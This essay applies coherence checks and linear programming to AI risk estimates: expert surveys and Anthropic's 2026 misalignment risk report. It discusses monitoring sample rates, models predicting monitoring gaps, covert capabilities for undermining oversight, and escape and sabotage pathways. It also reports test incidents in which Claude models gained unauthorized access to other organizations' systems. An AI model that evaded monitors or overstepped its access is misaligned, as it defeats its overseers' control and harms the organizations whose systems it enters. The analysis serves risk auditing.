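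Another question in the survey has both an overall and a conditional result. It asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two today. Overall, the median expert expected the number to stay roughly the same. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that it would reach four or more. These results can't be compared directly because the first is a number of countries and the second is a probability.

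If a respondent gave both figures as probabilities of the same event, one scenario would be enough to test her answers. Suppose she gives four or more authoritarian countries a 5% chance overall and a 25% chance under rapid progress. Her probability for rapid progress can be at most 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%. If she puts it at 30%, rapid progress alone contributes 7.5% to the overall chance, more than the 5% she gave, so her three answers are incoherent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a separate survey, also collected both overall forecasts and forecasts under a rapid scenario. An auditor who had individual respondents' answers could derive similar limits from it.

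A version of the test also works for forecasts of quantities. The median expert in LEAP forecast that Americans would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. If these are one person's midpoints, with losses equally likely to fall above or below them in each scenario, and her midpoint for moderate progress lies between them, her overall midpoint must too. It need not equal the probability-weighted average of the scenario midpoints, although expected values do combine that way.

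The published results do allow a weaker check of whether one person could coherently hold all the median estimates. Under rapid progress, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. These two estimates are coherent because an AI catastrophe is one kind of catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. Experts also gave a median 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 50% chance that such a disaster, if it happened, would come by 2035. If "happened" means "happened by 2050", these estimates imply a 31% chance of such a disaster by 2035. One person could coherently hold all these views, but that does not show that any actual respondent was coherent.

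The Forecasting Research Institute can find out more easily than outsiders. To estimate AI's share of the total risk, it divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same person's probability of a catastrophe from any cause, and found a median share of 67% under rapid progress. So it has each person's answers linked, and could check every respondent who gave both an overall probability and one for each scenario, if the scenarios covered every possibility.

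## Anthropic's August 2026 misalignment rating: totals, parts and verbal labels

AI developers mostly publish verbal risk ratings, unlike the LEAP forecasters, who gave numbers. An auditor can still check verbal ratings for coherence when the developer also explains how a total risk divides into parts, because the total has to be consistent with the parts. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 gives such a breakdown for "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the risk that a model working inside an organization deliberately tampers with the organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low".

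Anthropic attached no numbers to these labels. The numbers assigned to them below are illustrative assumptions, and Anthropic did not publish the resulting bounds.

### How the total divides

Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from misaligned behaviour by two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. In de Finetti's terms, the amount of harm is a random quantity and the risk is its prevision. The total is the sum of three risks:

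- *Covered risk* comes from misalignment that nobody intended and that does harm along one of eight listed pathways. The pathways include sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, escaping to outside computers and undermining decisions in major governments.
- *Uncovered risk* also comes from unintended misalignment, but by a route that is not on the list.
- *Engineered risk* comes from misalignment that a person or an AI put into the model on purpose.

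Covered risk has three parts. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. Unknown misalignment counts only if it is "severe", meaning that it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

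Each part is the probability that the misalignment occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic supports its ratings with eight numbered claims.

| Part of covered risk | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
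| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, with the probability already included (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Outside covered risk, engineered risk is rated "low" in Claim 8. Claim 7 is only that "threat modeling is sufficient", which amounts to treating uncovered risk as low without labeling it.

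The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls the breakdown a set of accounting identities. Mowshowitz agrees they are true but doubts they are useful, since nobody knows how to measure the pieces. They are still useful for a coherence check, because they constrain the estimates whatever anyone believes about the pieces.

However, the product of the three factors is exact only if the last one, the fraction of harm left unmitigated, weights each incident by the harm it would do without safeguards. For example, nine in ten incidents might kill 10 people without safeguards and 1 with them, while the remaining one in ten would kill 1,000 either way. The average incident would then kill 109 people without safeguards, and the unweighted average of the fraction would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Multiplying the two gives about 21 deaths, but the actual average with safeguards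 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9. The weighted fraction is about 0.93, which gives the correct average. Claims 5 and 6 concern whether harm is "likely" to be mitigated, so a reader could easily take them to describe the typical incident, although the worst incidents may be the hardest to stop.

### Turning products into linear constraints

A linear program cannot multiply unknowns, and each part of covered risk is a product of three. The auditor gets around this by working with running products. For one kind of misalignment, let *q* be the probability that it occurs, *g* the expected harm from it before safeguards, and *r* the expected harm after safeguards. Both *g* and *r* count the harm as zero if the misalignment doesn't occur. If the three factors are at most *a*, *b* and *c*, the constraints are:

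- q ≤ a
- g ≤ b × q
- r ≤ c × g

These constraints are linear because *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed numbers. The middle constraint treats harm "if it occurs" the same way as the conditional estimates in the escape example.

Chaining the constraints gives r ≤ c × g ≤ c × b × q ≤ a × b × c. This bound is the tightest possible because all three factors can reach their caps at once. So the program returns the product of the caps, which a reader could have worked out without it. But the program also accepts further constraints, such as an ordering of two risks, for which multiplying the caps would no longer give the tightest bound.

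The expected values of the parts then add up to the total, even if one kind of misalignment makes another more likely, so the auditor needs no assumption about how the parts are related. The only requirement is that nobody counts the same harm twice. If an engineered flaw and a natural one cause a disaster together, the developer must assign it to one part.

On the scale used here, the worst possible outcome is 1 unit of harm. The assumed upper limits are 0.01 units for "low" expected harm, 0.001 units for "very low" expected harm, and a probability of 0.01 for "very unlikely". Safeguards are assumed to leave at most 20% of the harm where mitigation is "likely" and at most 40% where it is "somewhat likely". Nobody rated how much harm pervasive misalignment would cause if it occurred, so that harm is capped at 1 unit.

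| Part | Expected harm before safeguards, at most | Fraction left, at most | Expected harm left, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Pervasive | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Context-dependent | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| All covered risk | | | 0.008 |
| Uncovered | | | 0.010 |
| Engineered | | | 0.010 |
| Total | | | 0.028 |

The total can reach 0.028, nearly three times the cap of 0.01 for "low", although none of the parts exceeds that cap. Anthropic's rating is still consistent with the labels, because the lower bound on every part is zero and the total could therefore be "low" or even "very low". The labels would guarantee a "low" total only if the caps on covered, uncovered and engineered risk added up to at most 0.01.

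More than two-thirds of the bound comes from uncovered and engineered risk. Anthropic spends about 36 pages on Claims 1 to 6 and about two on Claims 7 and 8. With these caps, even a perfect argument about covered risk would only lower the bound from 0.028 to 0.020.

Half of the bound on covered risk comes from pervasive misalignment, mostly because of the missing rating. If Anthropic had capped the harm from such misalignment at a tenth of the worst outcome, its contribution would fall from 0.004 to 0.0004. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6, arguing that pervasive misalignment could exist only if it had gone undetected, and that a company is unlikely to have mitigated a problem it hasn't detected. If that means safeguards might prevent nothing, the contribution rises to 0.01 and the bound on covered risk to 0.014.

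Adding up "low" labels also makes a more detailed breakdown look riskier. If a developer splits one "low" risk into eight pathways and calls each one "low", the upper bound becomes eight times as large, even though the models haven't changed. To avoid this, a developer has to use finer labels for the parts than for the total, or use numbers.

### A "low" part and a "very low" total

In explaining its new rating, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). But Anthropic rates engineered risk, one part of the total, as "low", which raises the question of whether the total can be "very low".

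If the labels are separate ranges on one scale, the total cannot be "very low" when engineered risk, one of its parts, is "low". For example, if "very low" means below 0.001 and "low" means from 0.001 to 0.01, engineered risk is at least 0.001. Harm is never negative, so the total is at least as large as any part and must also be at least 0.001.

If "low" means "at most low", there is no conflict. Engineered risk could then be 0.0001, which is both "low" and "very low", and Claim 8 would set no minimum.

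The official scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses overlapping ranges. It defines "unlikely" as 0–33% and "very unlikely" as 0–10%, so anything very unlikely is also unlikely. The US intelligence agencies' standard for analysts uses separate ranges, with "very unlikely" at 5–20% and "unlikely" at 20–45%. Both scales were made for ordinary events and don't suit catastrophes. On the IPCC scale, "very unlikely" pervasive misalignment could have a 10% chance, and its part of the bound would be 0.04 instead of 0.004.

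Mowshowitz objects that Claim 8 "sets risk to a minimum of Low anyway", which assumes that "very low" and "low" cover separate ranges. He strongly disagrees that Anthropic's arguments support "very low", and would be inclined to say "medium". But he also observes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition. This weakens his objection about Claim 8, because nobody can show that the ranges are separate without definitions.

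He also expresses doubt because Anthropic retroactively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, that correction appears in the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and came after Anthropic found that its biological filters had been off on its contractor platforms for eleven months. The correction therefore concerns a different risk and doesn't affect the sum.

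In Mowshowitz's outline of Anthropic's core argument, "very low" describes only covered risk. A "very low" covered risk is consistent with a "low" engineered risk on either reading of the labels. If the labels are separate ranges, these two risks make the total at least "low", which is the rating Anthropic chose. The labels conflict only when "very low" describes the total, as it does in the sentence about the overall designation.

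According to the same outline, Anthropic reasons that because engineered risk is low, it can analyze only misalignment that arises naturally. Leaving a term out of a sum is harmless if the term is small compared with the rest, but here the omitted term has a higher label than the one that remains. In the table, engineered risk can be 0.010 while all covered risk is at most 0.008.

### Uncertainty and the final label

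Anthropic raised the overall rating because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" (quoted in The Next Web). Two weeks before publishing the report, it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

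A company can coherently believe that its arguments support "very low" and still settle on "low" if the first label assumes that the arguments are sound. Suppose Anthropic was 90% sure of its arguments and expected 0.0005 units of harm if they held, but 0.02 if they didn't. Its expected harm would be 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00245, which is in the "low" range, although the most likely figure is "very low". A prevision already includes a person's doubts about her own reasoning, so "low" is then the correct label for the expected harm and doesn't add an extra margin of caution. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He would rate the risk at least "low" even if he accepted all the claims and changed Claim 8 to "very low".

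This explanation does not remove the clash over engineered risk, because Claim 8 is one of the arguments. If all the arguments hold, engineered risk is "low", so the total is still at least "low" if the labels cover separate ranges.

It is also hard to tell from the new label how much the risk rose. In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk very low but not negligible. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview again rated it very low, but higher than for previous models. So "very low" covers a range of risks, with Mythos Preview higher in that range than Opus 4.6. The change to "low" in August could have been a large increase, from the bottom of the "very low" range to the top of the "low" range, or a tiny one across the boundary between them.

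Research on verbal probabilities suggests that the people who agreed on a label may not have meant the same thing by it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled an intelligence estimate from 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The colleagues who had approved the phrase had meant odds ranging between 20 to 80 and 80 to 20.

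Defining probability terms only partly helps readers understand them as intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked members of the public in 24 countries what sentences from climate reports meant. People read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the term. A glossary at the front of a developer's risk report is therefore probably not enough.

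The Next Web reports that an instance of Claude, which reviewed the draft with access to internal discussions, wrote that Anthropic's decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company". Two senior employees could argue over "low" and "very low" while holding the same numerical estimate, or agree on "low" with estimates that differed tenfold. METR's external review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), could not establish which was the case because it was based solely on the internal version of the report. An auditor would have to ask the employees for their estimates, ideally before they discussed the label.

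### A chain of four "likely" steps

Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For much of that harm, the argument is roughly a chain of four likely steps: a misaligned model would make repeated attempts, some of them would happen where Anthropic has monitoring, the monitoring would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then stop the harm.

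If "likely" means a probability of at least 0.8, how likely is the whole chain? The answer depends on what each 0.8 describes.

| What is at least 0.8 | Lowest probability that all four steps hold |
|---|---|
| Each step, given that the earlier ones hold | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41 |
| Each step, taken alone | 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.20 |

In the first row, the auditor again uses running products. The probability that the first two steps both hold is at least 0.8 times the probability that the first holds, and so on for the later steps.

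In the second row, each step fails with probability at most 0.2, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.8. A coherent distribution reaches this worst case by putting probability 0.2 on all four steps holding and 0.2 on each of the four atoms in which exactly one step fails. Each step then holds with probability 0.8, and no two steps fail together.

Both bounds are below one half, so four "likely" steps don't guarantee a "likely" conclusion. To guarantee 0.8 for the whole chain, each step would need a probability of at least 0.946 given the earlier ones, or 0.95 taken alone. A developer could well believe its steps are this reliable, but readers can't tell that from the word "likely".

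The weaker bounds also weaken the bound on the total. If the chain applies to all the harm from known and context-dependent misalignment, and the fraction of harm left equals the probability that the chain breaks, then that fraction is at most 0.59 with conditional estimates, instead of 0.2, and the bound on covered risk rises from 0.008 to 0.016. The bound rises to 0.020 if the steps are rated alone. Both figures exceed the assumed cap for "low". These assumptions are unfavorable to Anthropic, which has separate arguments for irreversible harm, for customers' use of its models and for models that quietly underperform. A broken chain may also do no harm, for instance if the model's plan fails for another reason.

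Changing only the wording of the questions, to "if the earlier steps hold, how likely is this one?", raises the guaranteed minimum from 0.20 to 0.41, provided that people still answer 0.8.

### Why independence breaks the linear program

An auditor with only the stand-alone estimates might try to recover the higher bound by assuming that the steps are independent, which also gives 0.41. Two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. If those probabilities are known only to lie between 0.8 and 1, this condition multiplies two unknowns, so it isn't linear. It is linear if one probability has an exact value, such as 0.8, because the probability of both is then 0.8 times the other probability.

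Independence can't in general be rewritten as a set of linear constraints. If two distributions satisfy a set of linear constraints, any mixture of them does too, but mixing two distributions in which steps are independent can make the steps dependent. For example, two steps are independent in a distribution where both certainly hold, and also in one where both certainly fail. In an equal mixture of the two, each step holds with probability 0.5, so independence would require both to hold with probability 0.25, but they both hold with probability 0.5.

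For a simple chain, the auditor can find the lowest product without a linear program by multiplying the lower ends of the ranges, because the product rises with each probability. But when other answers link the steps, as when two of them can't both fail, the extreme may lie inside the ranges rather than at their ends. The auditor then needs a non-linear solver, which can be slow and may stop at a figure that is not the true bound.

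The independence assumption can also be false, and whether this matters depends on how the argument is structured. When every step must hold, failures with a common cause leave the whole chain more likely to hold than independent failures would. If the four steps each hold with probability 0.8 and always fail together, the chain holds with probability 0.8, compared with 0.41 if they are independent. When only one thing has to go right, a common cause makes failure more likely. Anthropic's third step is of this type, because the monitors need to catch only one of many attempts.

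One of Anthropic's monitors reads a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions from the most common coding tools, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the report. Suppose a model makes ten harmful attempts in those tools, and the monitor samples each attempt independently and detects every harmful one it reads. The probability that it catches at least one is then 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Random sampling is a good way to get independence because the developer creates it by design.

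But if the monitors would catch either all ten attempts or none, the probability is only 25%, the same as for a single attempt. If the model makes all ten where the monitors don't cover, the probability is zero. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring leaves out some use, and that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict these gaps. It adds that Mythos 5 and Model 2 did not name them when asked to guess the monitoring system's main weaknesses.

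The cybersecurity incidents show how failures can share a cause. Anthropic eventually found four, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set that also had internet access. The fourth incident, from January, was in that set and came to light only in August. Mowshowitz asks whether a company that overlooked this for so long would notice a misaligned model. The comparison is imperfect, since these were tests, not everyday internal use. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. This offers some reassurance about how common such incidents are, but less about how quickly its monitors would catch the next one.

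### Four lines of evidence and a shared weakness

Independence also matters for Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four sub-claims, each weaker than the conclusion. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" from experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" from experiments in training models to misbehave, "somewhat unlikely" from the training of the current models, and "unlikely" from the assessment of their behaviour.

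Several lines of evidence can be stronger together than any one of them alone. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that the misalignment exists, and each of four lines of evidence, taken alone, would lower it to 20%. Each line then divides her odds by 4. If the four lines are independent, both when the misalignment exists and when it doesn't, together they divide her odds by 256, which lowers the probability to about 0.4%. If all four are really the same piece of evidence, the probability should stay at 20%.

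Without any such assumption, the tightest bounds on her probability given all four lines of evidence are 0 and 1. Two findings that are each reassuring alone can be alarming together, as when a model behaves perfectly in every test and also recognizes every test. "Very unlikely" therefore depends on a judgement about how the lines of evidence are related, and an auditor could ask for that judgement.

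All four lines depend on Claim 1, that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. A model with such capabilities could look harmless in training, testing and use. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, as Mowshowitz notes.

Suppose the models have covert capabilities with a probability of at most 0.2 ("unlikely"), and pervasive misalignment has a probability of at most 0.01 ("very unlikely") if they lack those capabilities. Nobody has rated the probability of pervasive misalignment if the models do have them, so it could be as high as 1. By the law of total probability, the overall probability of pervasive misalignment could then reach 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208, about twenty times the assumed cap for "very unlikely".

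An auditor could reduce the upper bound by asking Anthropic's staff how likely pervasive misalignment is if the models do have strong covert capabilities. An answer of at most 5% would reduce the bound from 0.208 to 0.018. Reducing it to 0.01 with the other caps unchanged would require an answer of at most 1%, the same cap as for models without covert capabilities.

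## A panel of 272 experts on 24 AI risks: pooled answers and large problems

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks, including cyberattacks, job losses, false information and AI systems that pursue their own goals. An auditor doesn't have to guess the numbers, as with Anthropic's labels, but each number is an average over dozens of people. A full list of atoms for 24 risks also runs into the millions.

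### How the experts answered

The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons in between. It ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Harm was catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost at least $100 billion. Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

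The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe for the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, with dangerous capabilities the highest at 21.5%. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

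The points for each risk had to add up to 100, which prevented one kind of incoherence. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, also told experts to use the highest level that applied if several types of harm were possible. Without that instruction the levels would overlap, since a catastrophe usually causes lesser harms too. The levels still have a gap. A loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and too small for "catastrophic", so an expert who expected such a loss had to assign the points to a level that didn't fit.

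"Catastrophic" covers ten kinds of harm, and an outcome qualifies if it reaches the top level in any one of them. The 21.5% is therefore only an upper limit on the chance that dangerous capabilities kill more than a million people. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments with far lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they used a threshold of around 800 million deaths, so one person could coherently hold both views.

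Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts are not proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. Either problem could make every figure too high without making them incoherent.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts how likely it is that at least one of the 24 risks causes a catastrophe, and they caution readers against inferring a high probability from the separate figures. The bounds below are a calculation from their averages, not a result of the study. The calculation treats the 24 business-as-usual averages as one imaginary person's estimates and assumes no logical links between the risks.

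The probability that at least one of the 24 risks causes a catastrophe can't be lower than the probability for any single risk, so its lower bound is 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities. It equals 21.5% if the other 23 risks cause catastrophes only in futures where dangerous capabilities do too.

The upper bound is the sum of the 24 probabilities or 100%, whichever is smaller. The five figures in the table add up to 89.9%. The other 13 risks in the group of 18 add at least 130%, and the remaining six add at least 30%, so the sum is at least about 250% and the upper bound is 100%. A coherent distribution can reach this bound. If all possible futures form a circle with a circumference of 1, each risk can be an arc as long as its probability, starting where the previous arc ended. The arcs go around the circle more than twice, so every future contains at least one catastrophe.

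The bounds are wide, but the same figures determine the expected number of risks that cause a catastrophe. However the risks are related, this number is the sum of their probabilities, which is at least 2.5. The lower bound of 21.5% for the chance of any catastrophe is therefore strange, because it would require an average of almost 12 of the 24 risks (2.5 / 0.215) to cause a catastrophe within the same five years whenever any of them did.

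If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 93% or higher. But Saeri and colleagues think catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Positive correlation usually lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, though we can't tell from the averages by how much.

### The links decide the verdict

A sum of 250% would be a mistake if the 24 events were mutually exclusive. The auditor specifies whether they are exclusive when entering the logical links.

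The study's supplementary material describes the list of risks as designed to be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive". But according to the main text, dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap in practice, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

An auditor who took the first statement as a link between events would call the figures incoherent, and would be wrong even if the categories never overlapped. Exclusive categories mean that each catastrophe belongs under one heading, but two catastrophes, such as a cyberattack and a collapse of democracy, could still happen within five years. The sum cannot exceed 100% only if at most one risk can cause a catastrophe, which nobody in the study claims, or if the question is which risk will cause the *first* catastrophe, ties aside.

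The two highest figures show how much depends on the choice of link.

| Link between a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and one from weapons (21.0%) | Chance of at least one of the two |
|---|---|
| None | 21.5% to 42.5% |
| Every weapons catastrophe also counts under dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| The two cannot both happen | 42.5% |
| Each always counts as the other | Incoherent, because the two figures differ |

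The numbers are the same in every row. An auditor should therefore write down the links before looking at the answers and ask the people who wrote the questions to confirm them. Otherwise the auditor could choose a link that produces the verdict they prefer.

### What averaging does to coherent answers

So far the imaginary person has stood in for the panel. A real panel has many members, and its pooled estimate may have properties that no member's answers have.

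In the simplest case, every expert answers the same unconditional questions coherently. The mean answers are then coherent too, because the set of coherent answers is convex, so the mean of several points in the set is also in the set.

Medians don't guarantee this. Suppose investigators must blame an accident on exactly one of three causes, and three experts estimate the probability of each.

| | Cause 1 | Cause 2 | Cause 3 | Sum |
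|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second expert | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Third expert | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each expert's estimates are coherent, but the medians add up to only 30%. A developer that published the medians would appear to think each cause unlikely, even though one of them is certain to occur.

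Medians do preserve simple orderings, so if everyone rates a narrow event as no more likely than a broader one, the narrow event's median will be no higher either. This allows a firmer conclusion about the 2022 AI Impacts poll, where the median was 5% for a disaster caused by AI and 10% for what looks like a special case of it. If the same people answered both questions, and the second event really is part of the first, at least one respondent gave incoherent answers, though if different people answered each question, they may all have been coherent.

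Means have the same weakness when people answer different questions. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with two events, p and q, where each judge skips one question.

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 |
| q | 0.20 | – | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| p and q | – | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

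Each judge is coherent, but their average probability for "p and q" is twice their average for q alone, because Bob, who thinks the combination quite likely, gave no figure for q. The Delphi study also averages the answers of different groups of experts, since 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. Even if an auditor established a link between two of the study's risks and found that the averages violated it, every expert could still be coherent.

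Conditional estimates cause problems in pooling even when every expert answers every question. Let E again be a model escaping and K an escaped model causing a fatal accident. One expert thinks an escape is unlikely but would be very dangerous, and the other thinks it is likely but would not be very dangerous.

| | P(E) | P(K given E) | P(K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
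| Second expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The means are incoherent, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.09. A developer that averages its staff's answers for each step and then multiplies would report a 25% chance of a fatal accident, although both experts put it at 9%. It should average P(E) and P(K) separately across the experts, then divide the mean P(K) by the mean P(E), which gives a conditional probability of 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18. This equals the mean of the two conditional estimates, weighted by each expert's probability for the condition.

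Pooling can hide incoherence as well as create it. Suppose one person gives 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite, and another gives 0.3 and 0.5. Both people are incoherent, but the means of their answers, 0.5 and 0.5, are coherent. According to *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), the mean of incoherent people's probabilities is typically, but not always, incoherent too.

The same paper discusses geometric pooling, which always gives a coherent result for a list of events of which exactly one must happen. The analyst multiplies the n people's answers for each event, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose one person gives an event 0.9 and its opposite 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The arithmetic means are 0.65 and 0.25, which add up to only 0.9. The geometric means are 0.6 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. This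 is convenient for a developer that needs a usable figure, but the rescaled figures no longer show that the original answers were incoherent, so an auditor needs the individual answers from before any pooling.

### Disagreement and incoherence

Two experts who give 5% and 40% to the same event disagree, but neither has made a logical error. Predd and colleagues distinguish this disagreement between judges from incoherence within one judge's answers. If an auditor puts everyone's answers into a single linear program and finds no solution, the auditor can't yet tell whether disagreement or incoherence is responsible.

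With intervals, the auditor can separate inconsistency from disagreement. The auditor first tests each person's intervals alone with the usual program. Anyone who fails is inconsistent, regardless of what the others think. The auditor then enters the intervals of everyone who passed into one program, so that each event's probability must lie within every interval given for it. If the program has no solution, the panel disagrees. If it has a solution, one distribution fits all of these intervals, and the panel could agree without anyone leaving their stated range.

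Experts can disagree even if they never answered the same question. Suppose a security engineer puts the chance of an escape at 1–5%, and a colleague puts the chance of an escape followed by a fatal accident at 6–10%. Each interval is coherent on its own, but no probability distribution fits both, because the accident requires the escape. The auditor could pay the engineer 5 cents for a ticket on the escape and sell the colleague a ticket on the accident for 6 cents, gaining at least 1 cent whatever happens. The group is then sure to lose money, although neither member has accepted a sure loss.

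The auditor can also measure the gap by widening every interval by the same amount at both ends and using the program to find the smallest amount that allows a solution. Here that amount is half a percentage point, which lets both probabilities be 5.5%.

On a panel of 120 people, one outlier is enough to make the joint test fail. It is more useful to find the largest number of members whose intervals a single distribution can satisfy. The auditor can add one unknown for each person, which is 1 if the solution must respect that person's intervals and 0 if it may ignore them, and maximize the sum of these unknowns. This requires mixed-integer programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. *Generalized probabilistic satisfiability through integer programming* (2015) uses the same technique for a broader class of problems, with estimates from several people and either-or statements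 about probabilities.

Saeri and colleagues' published intervals are unsuitable for this test. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval around the 21.5% average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It shows how far the average might have moved with a different sample of experts, not what any expert believed. One expert could have answered 2% and another 80%. The study found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

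A Delphi study may reduce disagreement while creating incoherence. Participants saw charts of the group's answers to each question and could revise their own. Suppose an expert gives 3% to an escape and 2% to an escape followed by a fatal accident, then sees that other people gave the second an average of 10%. If the expert raises the second answer to 6% and leaves the first alone, an escape followed by an accident is rated more likely than an escape. The answers would have stayed coherent if the expert had moved both the same fraction of the way towards a coherent group average. An auditor of a survey with several rounds should therefore test the answers from each round.

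### Sixteen million atoms

All these tests start from a list of atoms, which doubles with each added event that has no logical links to the others. If the 24 risks have no logical links, each can cause a catastrophe or not, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 atoms. A program with one equation for each risk and one for the total would have about 420 million coefficients, which a large computer can hold. If the auditor kept all five levels of harm for each risk, there would be 5²⁴ atoms, or about 60 million billion.

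Without links, any 24 probabilities are coherent, so the auditor doesn't need the list. Questionnaires are difficult when they have many events and many questions about combinations of those events.

Computer scientists call the coherence test *probabilistic satisfiability*. In the form given in *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022), it covers probabilities, and upper and lower limits on them, for any statements built from *n* basic events with "and", "or" and "not".

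Probabilistic satisfiability is at least as hard as the *satisfiability problem* (SAT), a famous hard problem in computing, because it includes SAT as a special case. If every statement has probability 1, a distribution exists exactly when some combination of events makes all the statements true, and SAT is the problem of deciding whether such a combination exists.

A solution still needs few atoms. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) cites a theorem that if *k* estimates are coherent, some distribution with positive probability on at most *k* + 1 atoms reproduces them. This is because any point in a solid with *k* dimensions is a weighted average of at most *k* + 1 of its corners. For the 24 risks, 25 of the 16,777,216 atoms are enough. A reader could check such a distribution by hand, but finding the right 25 atoms is hard.

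Proofs of incoherence are harder to check. A reader has to confirm that the certificate's stakes make money in every atom, which can be a hard search when there are millions of atoms. But only the questions with non-zero stakes matter, so a certificate that involves four of the 24 questions requires checking at most 16 patterns of yes and no.

### Column generation

Each atom is a column of numbers in the linear program. Since a solution needs so few atoms, the auditor can start with a short list and add others only when they are useful. This technique is called *column generation*. Walley and colleagues credit Pierre Hansen, Brigitte Jaumard and others with using it to extend the linear programming approach to very large problems.

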